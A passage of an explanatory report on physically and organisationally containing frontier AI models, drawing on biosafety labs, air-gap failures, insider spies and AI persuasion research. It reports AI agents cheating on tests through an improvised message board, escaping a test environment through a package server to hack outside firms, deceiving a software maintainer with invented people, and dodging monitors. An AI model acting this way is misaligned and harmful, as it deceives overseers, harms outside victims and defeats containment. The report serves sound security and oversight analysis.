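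Officials aimed to finish the level-3 checks by the end of December 2026 and the repairs by June 2027, but had no opening date for level 4. The Kansas laboratory therefore has no operating record that could settle the disagreement between the two estimates. Research on Plum Island stopped in 2025, before the replacement was ready, though suspected cases are still diagnosed there. Werkmeister (2026) reports in *Suffolk seeks to take over Plum Island from feds* that Suffolk County now wants to take over the island and may open parts of it to the public.

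### What an island adds and what it costs

An island further protects against escape because it has few or no animals for the virus to infect, and everyone and everything has to leave through one or two harbours, where staff can check them. At Pirbright, by contrast, anyone could drive away with contaminated mud on their tyres. The water also makes it easier to define the area of an outbreak and persuade other countries that everywhere outside it is free of the virus.

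An island laboratory is harder to staff, supply and maintain. Workers and supplies have to come by boat, and scientists are harder to recruit to a place with no university nearby. Moving to the mainland did not make hiring easy, though. In May 2026 the director in Kansas still planned to hire 150 people to reach a staff of about 400, as Chilson reports. The laboratory had also needed an exemption from a federal hiring freeze, according to Salina Post's *Moran responds to negative National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility report* (2026). Maintenance costs rise with age at any high-containment laboratory, and one director told the GAO that he was taking money from other parts of his budget to keep up. Repairs on an island are slower and more expensive, which is a serious drawback because poor maintenance is a common cause of releases.

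If a laboratory studies germs that infect people, a remote site also puts its workers far from specialist medical care. The 2010 reviewers worried that even Manhattan, Kansas, a university town, had no doctors or isolation wards with experience of level-4 diseases. A worker who fell ill would have to travel to a specialist hospital and would carry the infection there.

### What would count as "no nearby hosts" for an AI

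For foot-and-mouth virus, a site has no nearby hosts if there are no cattle, pigs, sheep or deer that the virus could reach while still infectious. Planners can check this by counting animals. For a copied model, a host is any outside computer powerful enough to run it, and "nearby" means reachable by cable, satellite link or a drive someone carries out. NVIDIA ran its version of Kimi K3 on eight chips, so a site holding a model of that size would have no nearby hosts only if nobody could get a copy to eight suitable chips anywhere else, and more places have them every year.

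Another way to meet the test, following Winnipeg's example, is to surround the hazard with things it can't infect. An operator could encrypt the weights and keep the keys inside the site's own chips, so that a stolen file would be useless on other machines, much like the inactivated virus that Australia allows. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so an AI system or an insider who gained control of the chips might be able to copy the weights in usable form. Anyone who obtained the keys could also decrypt every copy already stolen.

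Australia's other precaution, leaving the live virus to foreign laboratories, would work poorly for AI. It protects Australian cattle because an ocean separates them from a leak in Europe. A country that banned frontier AI at home and bought access from abroad would still be connected to the foreign site through the internet, like every other country.

An outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease is also easier to find and end than a leak of model weights. Infected cattle usually develop blisters within days, and vets can then slaughter the herd. Britain stopped the 2007 outbreak after it had reached eight farms. In 2001 the disease spread widely before anyone recognised it, and Britain eliminated it only after killing more than six million animals. A copied model stored on a drive gives no visible sign that it is there, and whoever has it may want to keep it.

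## Cutting the site off from networks

A leaked copy of a model is hard to find and may be impossible to recall, so the best place to stop a leak is at the connections between the site and the outside world. An operator can restrict those connections in five main ways. Each stricter option removes something that developers now use to build, test or sell their models.

| Measure | Training | Testing | Deployment |
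|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered internet access | Agents can search approved parts of the live web | Realistic, but with real outside systems in reach | Normal service to customers |
| Internal copies of software and web pages | Agents practise on copies, which go out of date | Works if the copies contain all that a task needs | Staff can use the model; customers need a separate link |
| Cap on outgoing data | Almost unaffected | Almost unaffected | Plenty of text, little video |
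| One-way link, pointing inward | New data and updates can arrive | Results leave by hand | Questions arrive by cable, answers leave by hand |
| Air gap | Works on data that people carry in | Simulated targets only, with testers on the closed network | Only for people on the closed network |

### From a filter to an air gap

A filter is a gateway that checks each request to the internet against a set of rules, such as a list of approved sites. The operator has to judge every destination in advance, which is difficult because many harmless websites let visitors post messages or relay requests elsewhere.

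Keeping copies of software inside the site removes much of the need for live internet access. A model that is learning to program constantly installs free software packages, and the operator can store these on an internal server. An agent can't use that server to reach the internet if the operator loads it in advance and then disconnects it. But if the server fetches missing packages from the internet on request, an agent that takes control of it can use its connection. OpenAI's test environment had a server of this kind in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

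A cap on outgoing data can delay theft of a model's weights by months, but short commands still get through. Capping an otherwise open connection therefore protects less against escape than disconnecting the server entirely, even if the disconnected server is full of copies of the model.

A one-way link, or data diode, usually has a light source at one end of a glass fibre and only a light detector at the other, so data cannot travel back. An inward link lets in data and software updates, but the weights cannot leave through it. The sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived, so it has to send the file several times or add extra data for correcting errors.

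A link that only carries data out protects a site from incoming attacks. Guidance that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 2010 calls for one-way links from a plant's safety systems to its less protected networks. Engineers elsewhere can then watch the readings, but a hacker in the office network can't send commands to the reactor. An AI developer that copied this arrangement would leave a route out for the model's weights, so it would also need a cap on outgoing data. Installing one link in each direction creates an ordinary two-way connection unless something reliable checks the traffic.

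An air-gapped site can still train and deploy large models. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. At roughly four bytes each, that is 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives that can be carried into the site. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had set up a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network with no internet connection. Microsoft did this to protect the agencies' secrets rather than to contain the model.

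### Agents that learn by using the internet

An air gap is harder to reconcile with a later stage of training. After a model has learned from a fixed collection of text, developers train it to act as an agent, a program that takes a long series of actions with tools such as a web browser. The agent attempts each task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. An agent that will research companies or book flights needs practice searching the web and using other firms' services, which it can't reach from behind an air gap.

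The operator can build substitutes, such as a stored copy of the web and imitations of popular services. The stored copy lacks some pages and goes out of date, and an imitation may not have the faults and odd behaviour of the real service. Still, OpenAI moved all training of its most advanced models to a stored copy of the web in October 2026, so it evidently finds the loss acceptable.

Missing resources also create a security problem. During a training run in May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into the package server to get online, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident. That attempt failed, but later attempts by other agents succeeded.

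The same pattern appeared in July on a larger scale. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test they were taking. Agents improvised a message board to help one another cheat, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Difficulty probably explains part of this, since agents spent longer on the unsolved tasks. But an operator who cuts a connection without checking which tasks depended on it may give the agents a reason to attack the remaining barriers.

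### Five levels of protection against theft

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, gave the industry a common scale for security. Each of its five levels describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights:

1. An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000.
2. A professional who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 on the target.
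3. A criminal group or an insider, comparable to ten experts with several months and up to $1 million.
4. A routine operation by a leading state agency, comparable to 100 experts with a year and up to $10 million.
5. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion.

For the fifth level, Nevo and colleagues recommended a completely isolated network for training and research, along with physical limits on outgoing bandwidth. They doubted that companies could reach this level without help from government security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* of May 2026 has since set engineering requirements for it. The standard's air-gapped network would require companies to isolate frontier training fully, which OpenAI conceded in October it could not yet do.

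The scale measures only protection against theft. If a model hacks an outside server while its own weights stay in place, that does not count as a failure at any of the five levels. A level 5 network would make such hacking much harder, but knowing that a site meets level 5 is not enough to tell what its models can reach.

### How air gaps have failed elsewhere

Stuxnet, a program most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-known attack on isolated computers. It sabotaged the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. The security company Symantec traced the early infections to five organisations in Iran, apparently suppliers to the nuclear programme. Removable drives and equipment the suppliers handled could then carry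 the program into the plant. It also spread far beyond Natanz, and Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010.

In *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), the security company ESET reviewed the 17 known sets of malicious software built over 15 years to attack air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap. Researchers have shown in laboratories that a computer can leak data through sound or radio waves from its own parts, but ESET found no real attack that used these methods. An operator with a limited budget should probably control USB drives before paying for shielded walls.

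The American military had a similar experience in 2008, when an infected drive at a base in the Middle East introduced spyware that spread through classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon temporarily banned such drives in response.

Some supposedly isolated networks had already been connected to others without anyone noticing. In January 2003 a computer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. It disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already shut down for other reasons. In 2011 Sean McGurk, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that in hundreds of inspections of private companies' industrial control systems, his teams had never found one that was separate from the company's office network. On average they found 11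 direct connections, and in one case 250.

An AI data centre would be prone to the same problem. Its chillers, generators and power equipment come from companies that prefer to diagnose faults remotely, and each maintenance link connects the site to an outside network.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many air-gapped networks exist and spies don't disclose their successful attacks. The cases suggest that a real gap makes attackers work much harder, since all of ESET's examples needed something physical to cross it. By comparison, attackers can get into many internet-connected computers by guessing a password.

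However, this comparison probably makes an AI site look more secure than it is. The makers of Stuxnet had to get a program into a closed plant and then had little control over it. At an AI site, the operator has already put the system that might attack the barriers inside, on powerful computers, and that system can adapt to what it finds. Isolation may even make an attack easier to start, because updates are carried in by hand and often arrive late, leaving known flaws unrepaired. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used one such flaw, recently published, on a network that was easier to update than an air-gapped one.

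### OpenAI's test environment, July 2026

OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into software and retrieve a hidden text. The company had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a package server that could fetch software from outside.

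The agents got out through the server and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI gives the following sequence of events:

- **26 May:** Agents in a training run reached the internet through the package server. An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
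- **4–5 July:** The volume of agent activity crashed the server. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
- **7 July:** The tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 July:** An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day.

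The AI agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They were only looking for the answers to the test, but this still counts as an escape because they acted on computers outside the environment meant to hold them.

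The alert that led to the discovery came eleven days after the renewed internet access. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its data were affected.

The earlier warnings failed for an organisational reason. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, though another team had seen it in May. They treated the outage as server damage and repaired the server. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident,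 so this attack would be easier for them to detect than a new kind.

Outsiders have examined only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the 27 June decision to let the tests continue and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main evidence on why the warnings failed.

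### Tests that were never sealed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that built and hosted the tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the computers they were using had ordinary access.

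In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude attacked the real one, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the roughly one hour it was available. In the third it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything.

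Nothing was containing the models, so they needed no clever escape. It is less clear whether everyone involved had meant to contain them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that the test environment had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, the isolation existed only in Anthropic's instructions to the model. OpenAI had a similar incident with Irregular, and blamed a misconfigured environment for letting models onto the public internet during outside testing.

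Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. Further experiments suggested that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to do harm to finish the task. The company still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation would have protected the victims, but the models' recklessness needs a separate remedy because it could cause harm the next time a barrier fails.

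The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave agents internet access in a hacking exercise because a human hacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

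AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour. AISI is right that no model escaped from a sealed environment, but the case shows what current agents may do with an open connection that their operator considers reasonable. Of these events, which people sometimes group together as "AI escapes", only the one in OpenAI's July environment involved agents breaking through a barrier that the operator had built.

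### What developers do now

Both companies have moved towards stricter isolation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026), Anthropic admits that its tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Tests of hacking ability run offline by default, with a connection only to the model, and testers should check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation. On 9 October Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

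OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment in July and added independent layers of network control. On 20 September, a model in training still got online through a misconfigured server, and the company paused its most advanced training for 11 days. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the stored copy of the web. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI considers full isolation impossible for now, because running and monitoring tests still requires some outside connections.

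OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new arrangement. Some broke out of their virtual machines, and others found ways to signal between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI repaired the flaws and concluded that the agents had found no easy way to escape without its monitors noticing. It expects future models to find flaws it does not know about.

Of the five measures, both companies now come closest to keeping internal copies with a few approved connections. Neither has an air gap around its frontier training. Internal use is also less confined than research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, names sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) as the protection during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring once staff are using a model.

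An air gap would therefore require stricter isolation than either company has achieved. The obstacle OpenAI describes might be easier to remove at a purpose-built site. The people and computers that run and monitor the tests could be inside the isolated site, and a one-way link with a tight cap on data could send a summary to outside monitors. Those monitors could not send back a stop command, so someone inside would need the authority to stop a test.

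### Would a remote site have changed anything?

In each of these incidents the agents did their damage through a network, so moving the computers to a desert or an island would not have prevented it. The agents could still have reached Hugging Face's servers from there. A package server with no outside connection would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents used in July. In Anthropic's cases, someone could have tested the connection before the exercise began. AISI could have allowed access only to the sites that the exercise needed.

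The cases involving Irregular show that isolating a model's weights is not enough when an outside company tests the model, because the tester's computers can carry out the model's commands while the model stays on the developer's. Claude would still have attacked the same three organisations from the tester's machines if Anthropic had kept its weights in a bunker. A closed site that serves outside testers over a cable therefore relies on every tester to keep its own machines isolated. The alternative is to bring the testers to the site, which makes independent testing slower and gives the operator more control over it.

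Remoteness might make network isolation harder to maintain. Specialists in chips, cooling and network equipment mostly live elsewhere, and if a site is hours from the nearest airport, its operators have a strong reason to let them work through a remote connection.

### Signs that a gap is failing

A growing list of exceptions is the easiest sign to check. Each exception usually has a sensible purpose, such as updating software or letting a supplier monitor a pump. An inspector can ask for the full list, including who is responsible for each connection and when it will end. The inspector should then test the cables and settings directly, because written records can be wrong. The companies McGurk's teams visited had also made lists, and Anthropic had written in its instructions that the agents' environment at Irregular was offline.

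Shared services deserve as much attention as outside links. OpenAI's package server connected the agents to the internet and to one another. Many workloads used the same login, so agents on separate tests could leave notes and pass on what they had found. A server that both sides of a barrier use is part of the barrier, so anyone reviewing a site should look for logins, storage and update servers that supposedly separate systems share.

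On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, but the people who received it let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This helps only if the monitor raises an alert. Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 case when tested on it, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. An inspector can ask for records of the last twenty severe alerts, including who reviewed each one, how long the review took, and how many times anyone stopped the work.

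## Controlling who and what enters the site

People enter and leave the site every day, even if it has no network connection. Researchers train and test the model, operators keep the chips powered and cool, technicians replace broken parts, and guards watch everyone else. A guard post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five people allowing for holidays and sickness, so ten posts need about 50 guards. All of these people are insiders, meaning people with authorised access to a site, its systems or its supplies, so fences and remoteness offer little protection against them.

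### Four spies behind two fences

Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb, was about as closed as a large research site can be, yet historians have identified four people there who spied for the Soviet Union. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a fence nine and a half feet high around the technical area, topped with barbed wire and lit by 159 floodlights. A second fence enclosed the whole community. Censors read private mail from December 1943. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies, and Army security men kept watch in nearby towns.

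| Spy | What he had access to | How it got out | When the authorities found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, physicist | Nearly everything about the implosion bomb, which he helped to design | Meetings with a courier, Harry Gold, including one at a bridge in Santa Fe | August 1949 |
| Theodore Hall, physicist | Research on implosion | A report he handed over in New York in October 1944, then a different courier | By the early 1950s, without enough evidence to charge him |
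| David Greenglass, Army machinist | Bomb components | Sketches for his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and for Gold | June 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer, Army electrical technician | The bomb's firing circuit and some test equipment | Apparently through a lawyer in New York | 1955 |

The security forces at Los Alamos tapped phones and read mail but caught no spies, according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015). American codebreakers found Fuchs by decrypting Soviet cables, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Klaus Fuchs*. His confession led to Gold, and Gold led the FBI to Greenglass. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) describes how Seborer was discovered only because an FBI informant among American communists heard about him, four years after Seborer had left the country.

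In 1944 the project's official historians wrote that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign spies, as Aftergood (2014) reports. Hall handed over his report that October, so an operator's statement that nobody has stolen anything is weak evidence unless someone outside the site can check it.

The isolation did slow the spying, since each man had to wait for leave or arrange a meeting in town, but a few meetings were enough. Some experts think Fuchs saved the Soviet Union one or two years, although Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the time saved, because Soviet scientists repeated the work. If a thief carried a model's weights out on a drive, the buyer would have much less work to repeat.

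### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland, had made and posted the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

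Part of the evidence was genetic, as the spores in the letters included several unusual variants. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples from laboratories and found the same four variants together in only eight, and it traced all eight to a flask in Ivins's care. The National Research Council reviewed this work in 2011 and accepted that the results were consistent with the flask being the source. But it found that the Justice Department had overstated them, partly because the same variants might have arisen separately in another culture. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

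The FBI answered that it had also relied on ordinary detective work, such as records of Ivins's late nights alone in the laboratory before the letters were mailed. Few laboratories held this strain of anthrax, so the attacker was probably an insider somewhere, even if it was not Ivins. Laboratory staff can carry germs out by accident, as the SARS cases showed, but an insider who does it deliberately can also choose where the germs go. The attacker mailed the letters from a postbox in Princeton, New Jersey, roughly 200 miles from Fort Detrick.

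### An engineer at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the data centres where it trains AI models. His job gave him access to confidential details of the chips and the software that coordinates them. In May 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he began copying this material into a note-taking application on his company laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which got them past Google's software for detecting leaks. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023 to make him appear to be at work while he was in China.

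Google discovered the uploads that month, about 19 months after the first. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. As plain text, that would be about 6 megabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second link could carry in 48 seconds. A bandwidth cap that would delay the theft of a model's weights for months would not have affected Ding.

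A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood, and on 1 September he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He was appealing in October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

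According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That reflects badly on the defences, because a careful professional would presumably have been harder to catch.

### How well the controls work

Vetting means checking someone's history, finances and contacts before granting access. Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party in 1930, and British officials had a report of his politics. They discounted it because it came from the Nazi government, and vouched for him to the Americans. Vetting can also go out of date. A technician who passed a background check to work at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium left in 2012 to fight in Syria. Vetting probably keeps out many unsuitable people, but nobody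 can count the spies it deterred from applying. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on the strictest level of AI security, argued in *Security* that American clearances take too long for AI companies. Many of the companies' technical staff are also foreign citizens who would be hard to replace.

The best evidence for dividing knowledge comes from Los Alamos. Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, conclude that Seborer had only a limited view of the project, and that Fuchs knew as much about the implosion bomb as anyone. The division limited what Seborer could give away, but Fuchs needed to see the whole design to do his job. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held weekly technical talks despite the Army's complaints, but eventually agreed to exclude technicians. AI companies would face the same trade-off, and Thiergart thinks the strictest division would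 slow them down too much. Weights are easier to restrict than ideas, because a researcher can send tasks to a model through a controlled program without permission to copy them.

A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to be present, or to approve, when someone does something dangerous. The National Security Agency announced one for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, had taken a large number of classified files. The rule is a real obstacle to a lone thief but is weaker against coercion. The Northern Bank in Belfast needed two officials to open its vault, so in December 2004 robbers took hostages from both men's homes and left with about £26 million.

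Searches work best on things that are hard to hide. Night patrols at Los Alamos confiscated about thirty documents a week, but forgetful scientists had left these unsecured. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a worker at a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a little at a time, because he knew the plant wrote off small losses as normal. An AI site could ban phones and scan everyone for drives, which would make it much harder to walk out with the weights, but people could still leave with a training method they had memorized.

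### How organisations miss the signs

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected failures like these in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warn managers against assuming that insiders are a problem only for other organisations, that background checks will solve it, or that someone will act on obvious warning signs. Colleagues don't like reporting a friend, managers don't like losing an expert, and the relevant information is often split among several offices.

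The Army's vetting failed in the case of Ivins, whether or not he sent the anthrax letters in 2001. In 2000, he had written to a colleague about his own paranoid and delusional thoughts. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later reviewed his medical records with a court's permission and concluded that his history should have kept him from working with anthrax.

Seborer's employers did receive warnings about him. In August 1949 his commanding officer at a Navy laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk. A review board overturned the recommendation, and the following April the laboratory decided it could keep him. The board's caution is understandable, because the evidence concerned his communist associates and such accusations ruined many innocent people at that time. An operator needs a way to suspend someone's access while it investigates, without ending their career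 over a rumour.

### Chips, spare parts and updates

A site's operator has never met the people who make its supplies. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, far too many for a buyer to inspect one by one. Thiergart thinks the United States does not have time to move all of this manufacturing home, so sites will need other safeguards against parts they cannot fully trust.

Avoiding one network can give an attacker another way in. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, gave its members pagers because it feared that Israel could track their mobile phones. Israel had supplied the pagers through front companies, with explosives hidden inside, and set off thousands of them at once in September 2024.

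Software updates carry a similar risk. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The update had the company's genuine digital signature, so checking the signature didn't reveal the malicious code. The code went unnoticed for more than eight months.

Someone using the name Jia Tan did helpful work on XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files, for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. In February 2024 Tan released a version containing a backdoor. A Microsoft engineer found it five weeks later, after noticing that logins were half a second slow. A site that waited two months before installing any update would have escaped this attack but not the one on SolarWinds, and the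 wait would have left known flaws unrepaired.

AI systems can now attempt this kind of attack too, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer. A model at a less secure site could therefore tamper with software that a closed site later carries in. Remoteness helps a little, because every delivery arrives by one road and guards can open every box. But an attacker who sees the site's address on a crate knows which parts to tamper with. Buying spares in bulk, under another name and well before anyone needs them, reduces that risk.

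### How the risk grows with the staff

Suppose that each employee has the same small chance, *p*, of turning disloyal in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* employees turns that year is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The two values of *p* below are illustrative assumptions. The first is not absurd, since wartime Los Alamos had four known spies among a few thousand people, or very roughly one in a thousand.

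| Staff | If *p* is 1 in 1,000 | If *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

With the higher value, a site with 200 people has an 86 per cent chance of at least one disloyal insider over ten years. Operators of large sites should therefore plan for one. Vetting that made each person a tenth as likely to be disloyal would reduce the risk about as much as cutting the staff to a tenth, but such a large staff cut is rarely possible.

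A two-person rule changes the figures far more, if each person's chance of turning disloyal is independent of their partner's. If 1,000 staff work in 500 fixed pairs and *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance that both members of at least one pair turn disloyal in the same year is about 0.05 per cent, compared with a 63 per cent chance that at least one person does. But if one disloyal employee in ten manages to recruit or deceive a partner, the chance of the rule failing rises to about 10 per cent. The rule's benefit depends mostly on how often that happens, and life at a remote site could make it more common.

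### Living at the site

A remote site has some security advantages. The operator knows everyone who lives there, and a foreign agent cannot start a conversation with staff in a bar without somebody noticing. Travel rules are also easier to enforce. The staff can be small if the operator can automate maintenance.

However, a remote site may not attract the people it most wants. Thiergart says that leading AI engineers do not want to move to the desert. An operator with few applicants will be tempted to accept weaker ones, and may come to depend on a handful of specialists. Managers of small teams also have more reason to explain away a warning about a colleague. Suspending one of five people who can run the cooling system removes a fifth of the expertise, compared with 2 per cent if there are 50.

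Close friendships can have the same effect. According to the Nuclear Museum, Fuchs often lent his car at Los Alamos to the physicist Richard Feynman, whose wife was in hospital in Albuquerque. Fuchs's colleagues were astonished to learn that he was a spy.

More recently, in 2014, the Air Force implicated about 90 launch officers at Malmstrom, a nuclear missile base in Montana, in cheating on their proficiency tests. These officers, nearly half the base's total, were accused of either taking part or keeping quiet about it. All had passed the screening for nuclear duty, and they worked under two-person rules. The Air Force discovered the cheating by chance during a drug investigation. Cheating on a test is much less serious than treason, but the case shows that vetted people who live and work closely together may protect one another instead of reporting what they see.

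A remote posting probably makes it harder for outsiders to approach the staff and easier for the staff to overlook a problem among themselves. Rotating staff would make such oversights less likely, but more people would then know the site. The operator could also let staff report concerns to someone who lives elsewhere and does not work for their manager.

### When the system talks to its keepers

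Thiergart argues that developers should treat the AI as a new kind of insider. It works behind the barriers, may help run the site's computers, and talks to the staff all day. That gives it many chances to persuade someone to let it out, as Yampolskiy feared.

At least one insider has already taken a model's side, apparently without the model planning it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe that the company's LaMDA chatbot was conscious. He invited a lawyer to represent it, gave documents to a senator's office and published conversations with it. Google dismissed him. LaMDA was far less capable than current systems.

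The best measurements of AI persuasion come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

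In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Giving away part of an unexpected pound, as these donors did, costs almost nothing and feels good, whereas a trained guard who smuggles out a drive risks prison. A guard would also know they were talking to a machine, which the participants did not, and the operator would have warned them to expect manipulation. The AI's influence on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

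Other differences favour the AI. The participants had short conversations with a stranger, but a keeper might work with the same system every day for years, and nobody has yet measured the effect of that. An average shift in opinion is also the wrong measure for a closed site, which can fail if the system wins over just one person, perhaps someone lonely or in debt. The table above assumes that employees turn independently, but they don't if a single system talks to all of them, because an argument that works on one keeper may well work on the next, including the second person in a two-person rule.

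Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest that an operator could make an AI less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its messages. The AI's advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 55 words, with a wait of about 92 seconds before each, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It was still as persuasive as some of the best humans they could find, however, and such a slow system would be of little use for writing software.

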